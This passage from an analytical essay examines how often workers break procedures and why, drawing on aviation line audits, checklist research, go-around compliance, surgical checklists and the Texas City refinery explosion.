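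The second measurement is the median age of open waivers. Kelly reported that most of NASA's open waivers in 2003 dated from the years after Challenger, which makes their median age roughly 15 years. If a waiver has to stay open for a long time, an auditor can instead check when someone last tested the reasons for it.

The third is the share of requests refused, and it can mislead. The NRC's log has 131 entries from January 2000 to February 2025, excluding 54 for named individuals at one plant in 2002, and it marks two of the 131 as denied. That rate, under 2 per cent, makes approval look automatic, but some refusals probably happen in calls before a request is made, when plants discuss the problem with NRC staff. If a plant then drops the idea, the staff need not document it. The figure would be meaningful if the log also recorded abandoned requests. The NRC is certainly willing to punish.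 Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts 73 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2024, though some may not have involved power reactors.

The fourth is the number of repeats per rule. Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, appears nine times in the same log, including one denial, while the average is between one and two entries per reactor. The cause could be a badly drafted licence condition, poor equipment, or managers who are quicker to ask. The log includes the plant's name but not the licence condition involved, so an auditor would have to open the letters to find out. Adding the condition to the log would let anyone see which rules need rewriting.

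These measurements count only the exceptions people asked for. British Rail's shunters could not have applied for a waiver every time they met a wagon with a short shackle, and the Dutch squadron hid its illegal routines. A short list of waivers may mean the rules fit the work, or that people are breaking them without asking. An auditor can tell which only by watching the work.

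## How often pilots break procedures on purpose, and what it predicts

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using the lessons of its new teamwork course on ordinary flights. Check flights could not settle the question, because pilots tend to fly by the book when an examiner is grading them. Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to put observers in a spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights. Their method became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), and by 2013 its archive held more than 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that observers had seen at least one deliberate breach of the rules on 49 per cent of those flights.

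### How an audit works

An audit is useful only if pilots behave normally in front of the observer, and most of its rules exist to make that more likely. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, lists ten conditions that every audit should meet. The airline's management and the pilots' association sign an agreement not to use the observations to discipline anyone, and every pilot receives a copy. The observer asks the crew for permission and, if they refuse, moves on to another flight without asking why. Nobody writes down names, dates or flight numbers. Managers and the association each draw up a list of possible observers, and the airline invites only people on both lists, most of whom are its own pilots.

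Few crews refuse to be observed. Klinect and colleagues advise suspending an audit if many do, because widespread refusal means that pilots do not trust the audit. In more than 2,200 audited flights, they knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot for something an observer saw.

Observers train for about five days so that they record the same things in the same way. The training includes practice flights, after which they compare notes. In the cockpit, they speak up only if they see a safety concern. After the flight, they may spend three or four hours writing a phase-by-phase account of it.

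Before the analysis, representatives of management and the pilots delete from the audit records any "error" that broke none of the airline's written procedures. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations agency for aviation, gives the example of a missed callout, a phrase that a pilot speaks aloud at a set point. If the airline's manual does not require the callout, missing it does not count as an error. An audit therefore measures crews against their own airline's manual. Airlines that require more callouts give their crews more rules to break, so differences between airlines' results partly reflect how many procedures each has written down.

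Airlines' other data sources mostly miss ordinary shortcuts. Flight recorders show that an aircraft was too fast but not why. Pilots who report incidents leave out habits they no longer regard as unusual. ICAO's manual calls such habits "normalization of deviance", using Vaughan's phrase in its popular sense.

### What counts as a deliberate error

In an audit, "error" means anything a crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended, so the word covers violations as well as mistakes. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, sort errors into five types:

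- Intentional noncompliance is a conscious departure from a regulation or from the airline's procedures, such as running through a checklist from memory. It is LOSA's name for a violation.
- A procedural error is a slip by someone who was trying to follow the procedure, such as entering the wrong waypoint in the flight computer.
- A communication error is a misunderstanding within the crew or with someone outside the cockpit. For example, one pilot tells the other to taxi onto the wrong runway.
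- A proficiency error comes from a lack of knowledge or flying skill.
- An operational decision error is a choice that no rule covers but that adds unnecessary risk, such as flying into bad weather that the crew could have avoided.

The developers later cut the list to three types. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) describes the shorter list, which counts a failure to cross-check a setting as a procedural error whether it was deliberate or accidental. Figures for "procedural errors" from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, although observers still noted which errors they thought were deliberate.

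Observers cannot interrupt an approach to ask a pilot whether he meant to skip a callout, so they infer intent. Sometimes this is easy, because crews openly discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer. Otherwise, observers look for repetition. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of the flight, the observer records the misses as one violation, assuming that nobody forgets the same thing so often. James Klinect, who runs the company that conducts most audits, told a conference in 2013 that the method is "not perfect, but it gets us close".

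Repeating a violation isn't a reliable sign that a pilot intended it. A pilot who never learned a required call would miss it every time, and an observer would wrongly class that as deliberate. A pilot who quietly skips one checklist item on purpose would look forgetful. The first mistake raises the count of deliberate violations and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is more common.

The 49 per cent figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The observer's presence probably lowers it, because a pilot putting on what the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) calls an "angel" performance can easily drop a deliberate shortcut for one flight but cannot easily stop making slips. Airlines also choose to have audits and usually pay for them, so the archive may leave out the airlines with the most to hide.

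### What the audits found

The most common violations in the archive were small. Crews left out altitude callouts, ran checklists from memory, did after-landing tasks while the aircraft was still on the runway, or let the pilot who was flying by hand also change the autopilot settings. Pilots who broke a rule openly often thought they were saving time. These rules were workable, since a crew with a few more seconds could have followed them. The violations therefore give little support to the premise that people break rules because they have no choice.

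Another of Klinect's examples is more serious. A Boeing 777 was at 2,800 feet on its approach when the controller told the crew to keep to 160 knots. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to ignore this so that the aircraft would be settled at its landing speed by 1,500 feet. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain insisted on slowing down. They selected 126 knots and did not tell the controller.

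Controllers assign speeds to keep aircraft apart. Once the 777 had slowed to 126 knots, an aircraft following at 160 would have gained more than half a nautical mile on it every minute, while the controller believed that the gap was holding. The captain had a sensible reason for slowing, and he could have told the controller that he was unable to keep the assigned speed, but he did not.

Auditors judge how much violations matter by what happens next. They call an error mismanaged if it is linked to another error or to an "undesired aircraft state", in which the crew have put the aircraft in a less safe position, for example by lining up with the wrong runway. According to Klinect, about 20 per cent of violations were mismanaged. He later clarified that the label depends only on the outcome, not on how the crew responded.

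Violations seem to have ended badly more often than procedural errors in general, though no more often than errors of every kind. Merritt and Klinect report that about 25 per cent of all errors ended badly on 4,532 flights that observers watched between 2002 and 2006. Most of those were errors in handling the aircraft. Procedural errors made up half of all errors but a little under a quarter of those that ended badly, which implies that only about 12 per cent of procedural errors did, compared with more than half of handling errors. Most violations are skipped callouts and checklists, so procedural errors are probably the fairer comparison for the 20 per cent of violations that ended badly. The 12 and 20 per cent figures come from different versions of the archive, though, and some violations, like the 777 captain's, are handling errors too.

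In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell analysed 700 flights from 2019 to 2023 by the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, which flies transport and tanker aircraft. Crews deliberately broke a rule on 40 per cent of the flights, mostly by departing from a checklist or from the division of duties between the flying and monitoring pilots. Crews mismanaged at least one violation on 10 per cent of flights, but this rarely led to an undesired aircraft state. Cord and Powell conclude that the violations posed a low risk to safety margins.

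The 40 and 49 per cent figures do not show that air force crews are more disciplined than airline crews, because the share of flights with any error has varied widely between sets of audits. It was 64 per cent in the 1,310 US airline flights described in Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), about 80 per cent in Merritt and Klinect's figures, and nearly 100 per cent in the 2013 archive. Pilots probably did not get that much worse in nine years. It is more likely that the mix of airlines changed or that observers recorded more errors.

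Differences can be just as large within one airline. Helmreich and colleagues give figures for four fleets at the same company, as shares of all the errors that observers recorded. The last column is the sum of the first two.

| Fleet | Violations | Procedural errors | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced aircraft, first fleet | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Advanced aircraft, second fleet | 30% | 44% | 74% |
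| Conventional aircraft, three-person crew | 17% | 55% | 72% |
| Conventional aircraft, two-person crew | 53% | 20% | 73% |

Helmreich and colleagues think differences like these show that fleets have their own subcultures. They may be right, and a third person in the cockpit could make it more awkward to skip a checklist on purpose. But departures from procedure, deliberate or not, make up almost the same share of errors in every fleet. The fleets differed in how many of those departures observers classed as deliberate, which is the least reliable part of the coding. Some of the spread from 17 to 53 per cent may therefore come from the observers' judgements.

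These are also shares of errors, so they do not show how often each fleet's crews broke rules. A crew whose only error is a violation has a share of 100 per cent, while one with three violations among ten errors has a share of 30 per cent.

### Whether one broken rule leads to other mistakes

The finding that has attracted the most attention is that crews who break rules on purpose also make more mistakes. In the 2013 archive, flights with no violations averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. Violations could plausibly cause some of these errors. For example, a crew running a checklist from memory may overlook a wrong switch setting, which causes another mistake later in the flight. But the averages alone don't establish that the violations are the cause.

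But this effect looks too small to explain the gap. Flights with one violation had 1.8 more unintentional errors than flights with none. If 20 per cent of violations end badly, and each of those leads to one more error, a violation adds only 0.2 errors on average. To explain the whole gap, each violation that ended badly would have to lead to nine more errors. Observers may have missed some of the links, since a skipped briefing could leave a crew slightly unprepared for the next half hour without causing a mistake that an observer could trace to it, but they would have to have missed most of them for this effect to explain the gap.

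Something else probably increases both violations and mistakes. One candidate is the difficulty of the flight, because a crew coping with storms and late runway changes might cut corners and also make mistakes, but Klinect's data count against this. All the flights had about the same average number of "threats", the audit term for problems outside the crew's control that make a flight harder. Among the three airlines that Helmreich and colleagues compared, the one with the fewest threats per flight (0.4) had the most errors (2.5), and the one with the most threats (3.3) had the fewest errors (0.86). Difficulty may still play some part, because counting threats does not capture how hard each one was or how tired the crew were.

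Crews that face equal numbers of threats may still differ in other ways, and so may their airlines. Careless crews may both skip steps and make mistakes. Some airlines may tolerate shortcuts and train their pilots badly, or have manuals so thick that pilots break more rules both on purpose and by accident. Pooling data from such airlines could produce a gap even if no violation ever caused a mistake.

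Suppose observers watch 100 flights at a strict airline, where crews break a rule on 20 flights and make two mistakes on every flight, and another 100 at a lax airline, where crews break a rule on 80 flights and make six mistakes on every flight. Within each airline, violations make no difference to the number of mistakes. But in the pooled data, flights without a violation average 2.8 mistakes and flights with one average 5.2, the same ratio as Klinect's 2.1 and 3.9. Real airlines can differ this much, since the error rates that Helmreich and colleagues reported varied almost threefold.

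The audit method may also strengthen the correlation. An observer who notices more will record more violations and more mistakes. A crew that makes many mistakes is also more likely to repeat one, and observers treat repetition as a sign of intention. But they count the repeats as one violation instead of several mistakes, which partly offsets this effect.

Researchers could test some of this with existing records. Observers write up each phase of a flight separately, so researchers could count the mistakes a crew made before its first violation and compare them with mistakes in the same phases of flights without violations. Skipping a checklist before landing cannot cause a mistake before take-off, so if crews who later broke a rule were already making more mistakes than others, something other than the violation caused those earlier mistakes. The observation form reprinted in Flight Safety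 Digest also has a box for whether the observer watched the same crew on two flights. Researchers could therefore compare a crew's mistakes on a flight with a violation and on one without, which would rule out differences between crews and between airlines as an explanation.

An airline can use violations as a warning sign even if they do not cause the other errors, but the cause matters when it decides how to respond. If carelessness or poor training produces both, penalising crews who skip callouts would get the callouts made but would not prevent most of the other errors. Similarly, the FAA tells airlines to check, after a campaign to improve checklist use, whether crews are catching more errors or the improvement is "simply cosmetic".

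### Disregard for rules or badly designed procedures

Helmreich and colleagues offer two explanations for frequent violations. Pilots may have become complacent about rules, in which case the airline needs stronger leadership and better role models. Or the procedures may be badly designed, in which case the airline needs to review and revise them. The researchers think both are usually true at once. Merritt and Klinect lean towards the second, writing that a high violation rate can often mean that an airline has too many procedures, and that many violations are "proven shortcuts".

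The FAA suggests that if 5 per cent of crews make an error with a particular callout, the problem may be those crews, but if 50 per cent make it, the problem is probably the callout. It may come at a bad moment, take too long or distract the pilots from something more important.

An airline needs a separate figure for each procedure to apply this test, and the archive's 49 per cent covers all procedures together. If an airline had 20 such rules, and crews broke each one independently on 3.3 per cent of flights, 49 per cent of flights would include at least one violation, yet all 20 rules would pass the FAA's test. If instead half the crews skipped one unpopular callout and every crew followed all the other rules, the total would be almost the same, but the airline should probably rewrite that callout. An audit report shows which procedures crews break most, and Klinect and colleagues recommend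 treating these as targets for change.

Even with those figures, the test is only a starting point. It does not cover a rule that 25 per cent of crews break. It can also make a widespread bad habit look like a bad rule. The road company's drivers would still have needed seat belts if all of them had only pretended to fasten them. If half the crews at an airline skip a tedious but necessary check, the FAA would, by its own reasoning, blame the procedure, when the fault may lie with managers who let the habit spread.

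Other comparisons could help separate the causes. US regulations forbid crews at every US airline from holding conversations that are not essential to the flight while below 10,000 feet, except when cruising. If crews at one airline follow this rule and crews at another do not, the rule is evidently workable, and the cause more likely lies with the second airline. Observers also note whether a flight left late. If crews skip a step mainly on late flights, they are probably under pressure to hurry through a sound procedure. If they skip it just as often on punctual flights, the step may be badly placed, or skipping it may have become a habit.

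Auditors can also ask the pilots. In ICAO's method, the observer briefly interviews the crew during a quiet part of the flight and asks for suggestions to improve safety and training. Crews may blame the procedure to excuse themselves, as supporters of enforcement would expect, so their answers are more useful when they explain what makes a rule hard to follow than when they only call it pointless.

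Cord and Powell recommend treating violations as signs of a flawed process. After analysing violations, Air Mobility Command simplified checklists, improved aircraft systems and changed procedures, which shows that a large organisation can respond to violations without looking for someone to blame. Cord and Powell do not report whether crews broke fewer rules afterwards, so it is unclear whether the procedures were the cause. They also have an interest in the method, since Cord works in the command's flight safety office and Powell's company carries out the audits. Violations rarely had consequences, which could mean that the rules were unnecessary or that, as in Rasmussen's model, other defences held.

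Helmreich and colleagues advise airlines to take a non-punitive attitude towards errors but to keep enforcing procedures when crews violate them. But the audit works only because the airline promises not to punish the violations that observers see. An airline that runs the audit and otherwise enforces its procedures gives up the chance to punish a few hundred crews in return for a fairly accurate count of violations, and the procedures remain binding on all other flights.

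Auditing the same airline before and after it changed a procedure would give better evidence than any of these comparisons. Helmreich and colleagues mention one such case, in which unstable approaches fell by 70 per cent.

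## Whether rewriting a procedure restores compliance: checklists and go-arounds

Researchers have spent decades studying why pilots depart from checklists. Airline pilots typically set their switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. One pilot then reads the most important items aloud from a card or screen, and the other looks at each item and answers. Because the checklist is a second check of work the crew has already done, it protects them only if someone actually looks at each item.

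### Why checklists fail in use

On 16 August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats retracted. Without enough lift, the aircraft crashed just beyond the runway, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The taxi checklist included the flaps, but the crew never ran it. During the taxi the controller had given them a different, shorter runway, and they had to work out whether the aircraft was light enough to use it. The alarm that should have warned them that the flaps were up had no electrical power.

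Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major American airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. These omissions need not be due to carelessness. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) found memory failures in about 6 per cent of a random sample of 1,299 incident reports, and they attribute such failures to the way normal memory handles routine, well-practised work.

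Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied checklists for NASA from 1990 onwards and found that the checklists themselves caused some of the trouble. Some items depended on people outside the cockpit, such as cabin crew reporting that passengers were seated. A pilot who reached such an item too early had to stop and remember to come back to it. Interruptions had the same effect. An article for the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, calls any checklist with two or more items "an invitation for an interruption". Degani and Wiener advised airlines to put the most critical items first, so that crews would probably finish them before being interrupted.

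Many airlines rewrote their checklists using this advice. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) then looked at how crews were using them. Berman, an airline pilot as well as a researcher, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat and tried to record every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, of which 194 concerned checklists. The researchers proposed the reasons in the table themselves and call them somewhat speculative.

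| What the pilots did | Times | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and used the checklist as a to-do list | 48 | It saves time, and one checklist repeated almost the whole flow |
| Answered without looking, or without noticing that the setting was wrong | 43 | They remembered setting the item, or expected it to be right |
| Left out an item or gave an incomplete answer | 42 | Someone interrupted, or they put the item off and forgot it, though often there was no visible cause |
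| Started the checklist at a bad moment | 31 | They managed competing tasks poorly |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | After long practice, reading each line feels slow |
| Failed to call for the checklist | 13 | Something distracted them, though the other pilot usually noticed |

On average, crews departed from their checklists about three times per flight. The researchers think this is well under 1 per cent of the opportunities to do so, since one airline's checklists contained 197 questions and answers, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways. They were more worried that crews corrected only 14 per cent of these departures.

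Reciting a checklist from memory is a clear violation, but Dismukes and Berman think that most of the deviations from procedure were unwitting. The threat of a penalty is unlikely to stop pilots from doing something they do not know they are doing. Hurrying to make up time does not seem to explain the deviations either, since late flights had no more of them than punctual ones, though only 15 flights were late.

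Crews who deviated from checklists more often before take-off also did so more often afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that some crews are consistently less careful than others and that better checklists would not eliminate all deviations. But Berman noticed more deviations in the aircraft he knew best, and that alone could make some flights look worse throughout.

### How an airline can redesign a procedure

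Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009) described research in which they rode on routine flights to see how cockpit work really unfolds. Their slides include the moment after engine start when the captain asks for flaps and taxi clearance in a single call. On paper, the first officer sets the flaps, checks that they have moved, gets the clearance by radio and then begins the checklist. Suppose an airline finds that its crews sometimes forget the flaps at this point. It could redesign the procedure in five steps:

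1. Map the real flow. Observers write down everything that happens between the captain's call and the end of the checklist, including radio messages and signals from ground staff.
2. Find the collisions. The controller may reply with a long taxi route before the first officer has touched the flap lever. The checklist also makes the first officer look down when both pilots should be looking outside. Berman saw a captain call for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection. At one airline, crews had to check the final weight figures just after leaving the gate, so they usually did it while starting the engines or taxiing across a crowded ramp.
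3. Move or cut steps. The first officer now sets and checks the flaps before anyone asks for clearance, and the crew finish the weight figures and the checklist before the aircraft moves. They check the flaps once more at the runway, because a late change of runway can change the setting.
4. Try the new version with crews. They fly it in a simulator, where an instructor interrupts them and changes the runway.
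5. Observe again. The observers count missed flap settings as before, and also look for new problems. If aircraft now stand for longer on a busy ramp, ground controllers may hurry crews along, and the crews may go back to running the checklist on the move.

An airline cannot know whether a redesign worked unless it checks the results. Dismukes and Berman saw airlines rewrite two checklists during their study but do not report whether crews made fewer errors afterwards. One airline fixed an approach checklist that crews had been forced to pause until it was time to tell the flight attendants to sit down.

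The other rewrite shows how hard it is to word a single item well. After take-off, one pilot read out "Pressurization" and answered "Checked", which was supposed to cover four switches and two gauges. The check matters because in 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a wrong pressurisation setting on two checklists and passed out, and all 121 people on board died. The rewrite changed the item to "Bleeds and Packs" and the answer to "On and Auto", which named the switches. But Dismukes and Berman thought the new wording still did not direct pilots to everything they had to check. Splitting it into two items would help, but would make the checklist longer and other items easier to miss.

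Sometimes it may be better to accept a departure from procedure. Pilots must call out when they are 1,000 feet from the altitude where they will level off, just before an automatic chime sounds. Crews missed or delayed this call about a third of the time. They have only a few seconds to make it and are often busy with something else. Dismukes and Berman doubt that telling pilots to try harder would change much. They suggest studying whether airlines should let the chime prompt the call and work instead on preventing pilots from entering the wrong altitude. This would loosen the rule but focus effort on the more dangerous error.

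Dismukes and Berman have the impression that checklists are much better designed than when Degani and Wiener studied them. But the earlier study did not count errors, so nobody can say how much compliance has improved.

### The go-around rule

An approach is unstable if an aircraft close to the ground is outside set limits for speed, rate of descent or flight path, or is not ready to land. Most airlines then require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. In the audit archive, 4 per cent of flights had an unstable approach. Werfelman reports that crews went around in 3 per cent of those cases and landed uneventfully in 87 per cent. In the other 10 per cent, they landed too far along the runway, too short or well off its centreline.

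Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, also put compliance with go-around policies at about 3 per cent. They call this low compliance arguably the greatest threat to flight safety and estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. They multiply 65 per cent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83 per cent, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented. But excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, make up only about a third of all accidents. If the 83 per cent applies only to them, the estimate falls to about 27 per cent, which is still large.

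Going around has its own dangers. Crews told the project that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. Out of 10,000 flights, about 400 would have an unstable approach, 12 crews would go around and 40 would land badly. If every crew obeyed the rule, there would be 388 more go-arounds, about 39 of them with a potentially hazardous outcome. Landing long on a short, wet runway is probably worse than briefly flying too fast with the flaps out, so the rule could still be useful, but applying it to every unstable approach might gain less than its supporters expect.

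### Whether pilots think the rule is unrealistic

Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots and concluded that pilots did not see the go-around criteria as realistic. Their best evidence is that many airlines want the aircraft stable by 1,000 feet, but pilots thought they should be on the right path by about 800 feet and could correct speed and descent rate until about 500. Berman's flights support this a little. Of the nine crews who were still unstable at their airline's final checkpoint, one went around and the other eight became stable before landing, five of them by 500 feet. However, one of the eight became stable only at 200 feet and landed long.

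The survey also casts doubt on whether crews ignore the rule because they disagree with it. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing to recall one or the other. On a six-point scale of agreement with their company's policy, those recalling a go-around averaged 4.29 and those recalling a landing averaged 4.24. Both groups agreed with the policy on the whole, and about equally.

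Fear of punishment did not differ significantly between the two groups either. Half of the pilots recalling a go-around said their company reprimanded pilots for flying unstable approaches, as did 45 per cent of those recalling a landing.

Pilots who went around and pilots who landed differed most in how risky the situation had seemed to them, rating the risk at 4.20 and 2.36 respectively. People may remember a situation as riskier if they acted on the risk, so the real gap is probably smaller. Pilots who went around were also about four times as likely to recall someone prompting the crew to go around. If those memories are right, a clear call from the other pilot might improve compliance more than changing the height in the manual.

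Managers seemed to take little interest. Of the 128 surveyed, only a third claimed to know how often the industry's pilots complied, and those who gave a figure guessed 20 per cent on average. Many airlines had also programmed their flight-data systems to report an approach only if the crew exceeded more than one limit, although exceeding one was enough to require a go-around. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about such approaches if managers do not want to hear about them.

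### What the project recommended

Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines both revise the rule and manage it. Airlines would drop criteria that even very low-risk approaches can fail, and set separate heights for checking the flight path, checking speed and making the final decision. Crews could also use some judgement within limits set in advance by the company. For example, an airline that requires a go-around unless the aircraft touches down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway could allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. All the pilots would have to agree to this before the descent, and the runway would have to exceed the necessary length by a fixed margin. On a short, slippery runway, the limit would stay at seven seconds. This is a waiver with its conditions written in advance, much like an entry in a minimum equipment list.

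Airlines would set targets for compliance with the rule and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The project also favoured automatic warnings of an unstable approach, as possibly the single most effective measure. A warning makes the danger obvious to both pilots, so a first officer does not have to challenge the captain alone.

Revising the criteria for a stable approach would make the compliance rate a poor measure of whether the revision worked. Suppose an airline has 400 unstable approaches and 12 go-arounds, then narrows its definition of "unstable" so that the 250 mildest cases no longer count. If all 12 go-arounds were among the other 150, compliance rises from 3 to 8 per cent even though pilots fly no differently. The airline would have to track something the new definition does not affect, such as how often its aircraft land long.

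The project's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the new criteria. There is little evidence about the results. *To Go-Around or Not to Go-Around*, a workshop notice from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), appeared soon after the report and states that efforts to improve compliance had little effect. But those efforts came before airlines could have acted on the recommendations.

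Dismukes and Berman think an airline should change a limit that is too cautious for real operations, and that if it means the limit to have no exceptions, it should explain why and insist on it in training and checks. They think the worst choice is to keep a limit that pilots routinely break, because this encourages them to depart from other procedures too.

### Airlines that did better

A couple of airlines told the researchers privately that their pilots complied with the go-around rule almost every time. If so, the rule is workable, and the other airlines have not made their crews follow it. But managers' reports of compliance are unreliable. About a fifth of the managers surveyed said their flight data showed compliance above 50 per cent, and the researchers doubted that so many could be right.

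Helmreich and colleagues report a 70 per cent fall in unstable approaches after an airline changed its approach procedures, but this doesn't show whether crews went around more often. They mention the fall in one clause, without naming the airline or saying how many flights observers watched. Without the number of flights, it is hard to judge whether the fall was due to chance. If observers watched 250 flights before the change and 250 after it, for example, unstable approaches could have fallen from ten to three. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, 13 unstable approaches would split at least that unevenly about one time in eleven. An airline is also more likely to change its procedures after an unusually bad audit, and the next audit would probably look better even without the change.

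Some airlines in the audit archive have unstable approaches on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. They typically want the aircraft stable by 1,500 feet, so that crews have time to correct their speed well before landing. They also ask pilots who have flown an unstable approach what happened. These airlines made the rule stricter and applied it earlier in the approach, when it was easier to follow, which is almost the opposite of giving up a commitment because people do not keep it.

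The 1,500-foot target and the conversations may not be the cause, since airlines that use them may also train their pilots better. Training probably matters, because 70 per cent of the unstable approaches in the archive had no clear link to weather, controllers or other outside problems. Auditors attributed these to poor hand flying, which rewording the go-around rule would not improve.

### The surgical checklist

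Surgery gives a better test of a new procedure because researchers have counted deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. After staff began using a 19-item checklist at three points in each operation, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of patients for whom staff took all of six basic safety steps rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

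Local teams first looked for weaknesses in their own hospital's practice, then introduced the checklist with lectures and direct guidance. The study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew researchers were watching, so it cannot separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the attention that came with it.

Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted one. Hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but the death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in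 the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as Haynes and colleagues found is very unlikely.

The simplest explanation is that a hospital can report a checklist as complete when staff have hurried through it, just as Berman's pilots sometimes answered without looking. If so, Ontario's reporting rule may have produced little more than compliance on paper. Other possible explanations are that Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of what was on the list, or that the gains in the earlier study came from something other than the checklist.

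### Text or follow-up

Rewriting probably matters most for checklists, because crews often depart from them unwittingly and some items come up when the crew are busy with something else. For go-arounds, follow-up probably mattered more. Most airlines have had broadly similar rules for years and ignored the results, while the airlines with the fewest unstable approaches talk to the pilots involved. But the Ontario results suggest that follow-up has to find out how people are doing the work, since counting completed forms seems to have achieved little. None of these studies measured the effect of changing only the text.

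An airline could test this fairly cheaply. It could give one fleet new approach criteria, have managers talk to crews after every unstable approach in a second, do both in a third and change nothing in a fourth. Flight recorders cover every flight, so the airline would not have to rely on a few hundred observations. With 20,000 flights in each fleet, it would expect about 800 unstable approaches in the unchanged one, and a 70 per cent cut in any of the others would be easy to detect. It would have to judge all four fleets by the old criteria, so that a change in the definition of an unstable approach could not pass for an improvement.

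## Safety systems that existed on paper: Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and Nimrod

Every year, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City certified that the start-up procedure for one processing unit was current, even though the refinery had computer records of crews departing from it on nearly every start-up. On 23 March 2005 the unit overflowed and exploded, killing 15 contractors and injuring 180 people.

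### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The procedure told operators to fill the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet and let an automatic valve send the excess to storage. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the crew that day pumped in liquid for more than three hours with the outlet closed. The gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower and was badly calibrated. Sixteen minutes before the explosion it showed 7.9 feet, although the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had also failed. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum that fed the stack.

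The Board's investigators went through the computer records of all 19 start-ups from April 2000 to the day of the accident. In 15 of them the crew filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge, and in eight of those the level stayed there for more than an hour. The pressure passed its alarm limit in 14 of the 19 start-ups. Only one start-up kept both level and pressure within limits. Nobody had investigated any of the first 18, and engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the deviations.

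The operators overfilled the tower because the level swung sharply in most start-ups, and a low level could badly damage the furnace. For the same reason they often worked the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure required automatic control. Over the 19 start-ups the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The Board concluded that the operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much.

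Anyone who judged these habits by their results would have approved of them. *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) reports that 14 experienced operators, filmed filling railcars and trucks at a petrochemical plant, departed from the written method in 32.9 per cent of 1,422 steps. Because the workers completed every task, the paper suggests that the departures were positive. It then sorts them partly by how workers explained them, for example as the normal way of doing the job or as a way to save time. The Texas City crews had also completed 18 start-ups, and could have given the same explanations. Even if each start-up had carried a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, they would have had about a 40 per cent chance of completing all 18 without one.

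BP said afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion. That is probably true, because the most important step was opening the outlet valve, and nobody had a good reason to skip it. The operator at the control board believed he had been told to keep the valve closed because the storage tanks were full. The man who gave him the instruction remembered it differently, and the night crew had recorded in the log only that they had "packed" the unit with liquid. The written procedure did not include an explanation of why the valve mattered or a step for comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. It also did not cover stopping a start-up halfway and having another crew resume it, which is what happened that day.

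Managers had also taught crews to treat the procedure lightly. Refinery policy required a hazard review before anyone changed a procedure, but supervisors let operators write "not applicable" beside any step and proceed differently. A trainee signed off many tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them.

### The rules that managers broke

Several of the neglected rules were workable ones that applied to managers. Company standards called for replacing a vent stack of this kind with safer equipment, such as a flare, when it had a major modification. In 1997 Amoco, which then owned the refinery, replaced the drum and stack with similar ones. In 2002, after Amoco had merged with BP, BP engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP's guidelines required technically trained supervision during a start-up, but there was none. Nobody carried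 out the pre-start-up safety review, which would have cleared non-essential people from the area. Someone had marked the analysis of where to put the trailers as complete without doing a significant hazard analysis. Managers knew that the tower's gauge was faulty and started the unit anyway.

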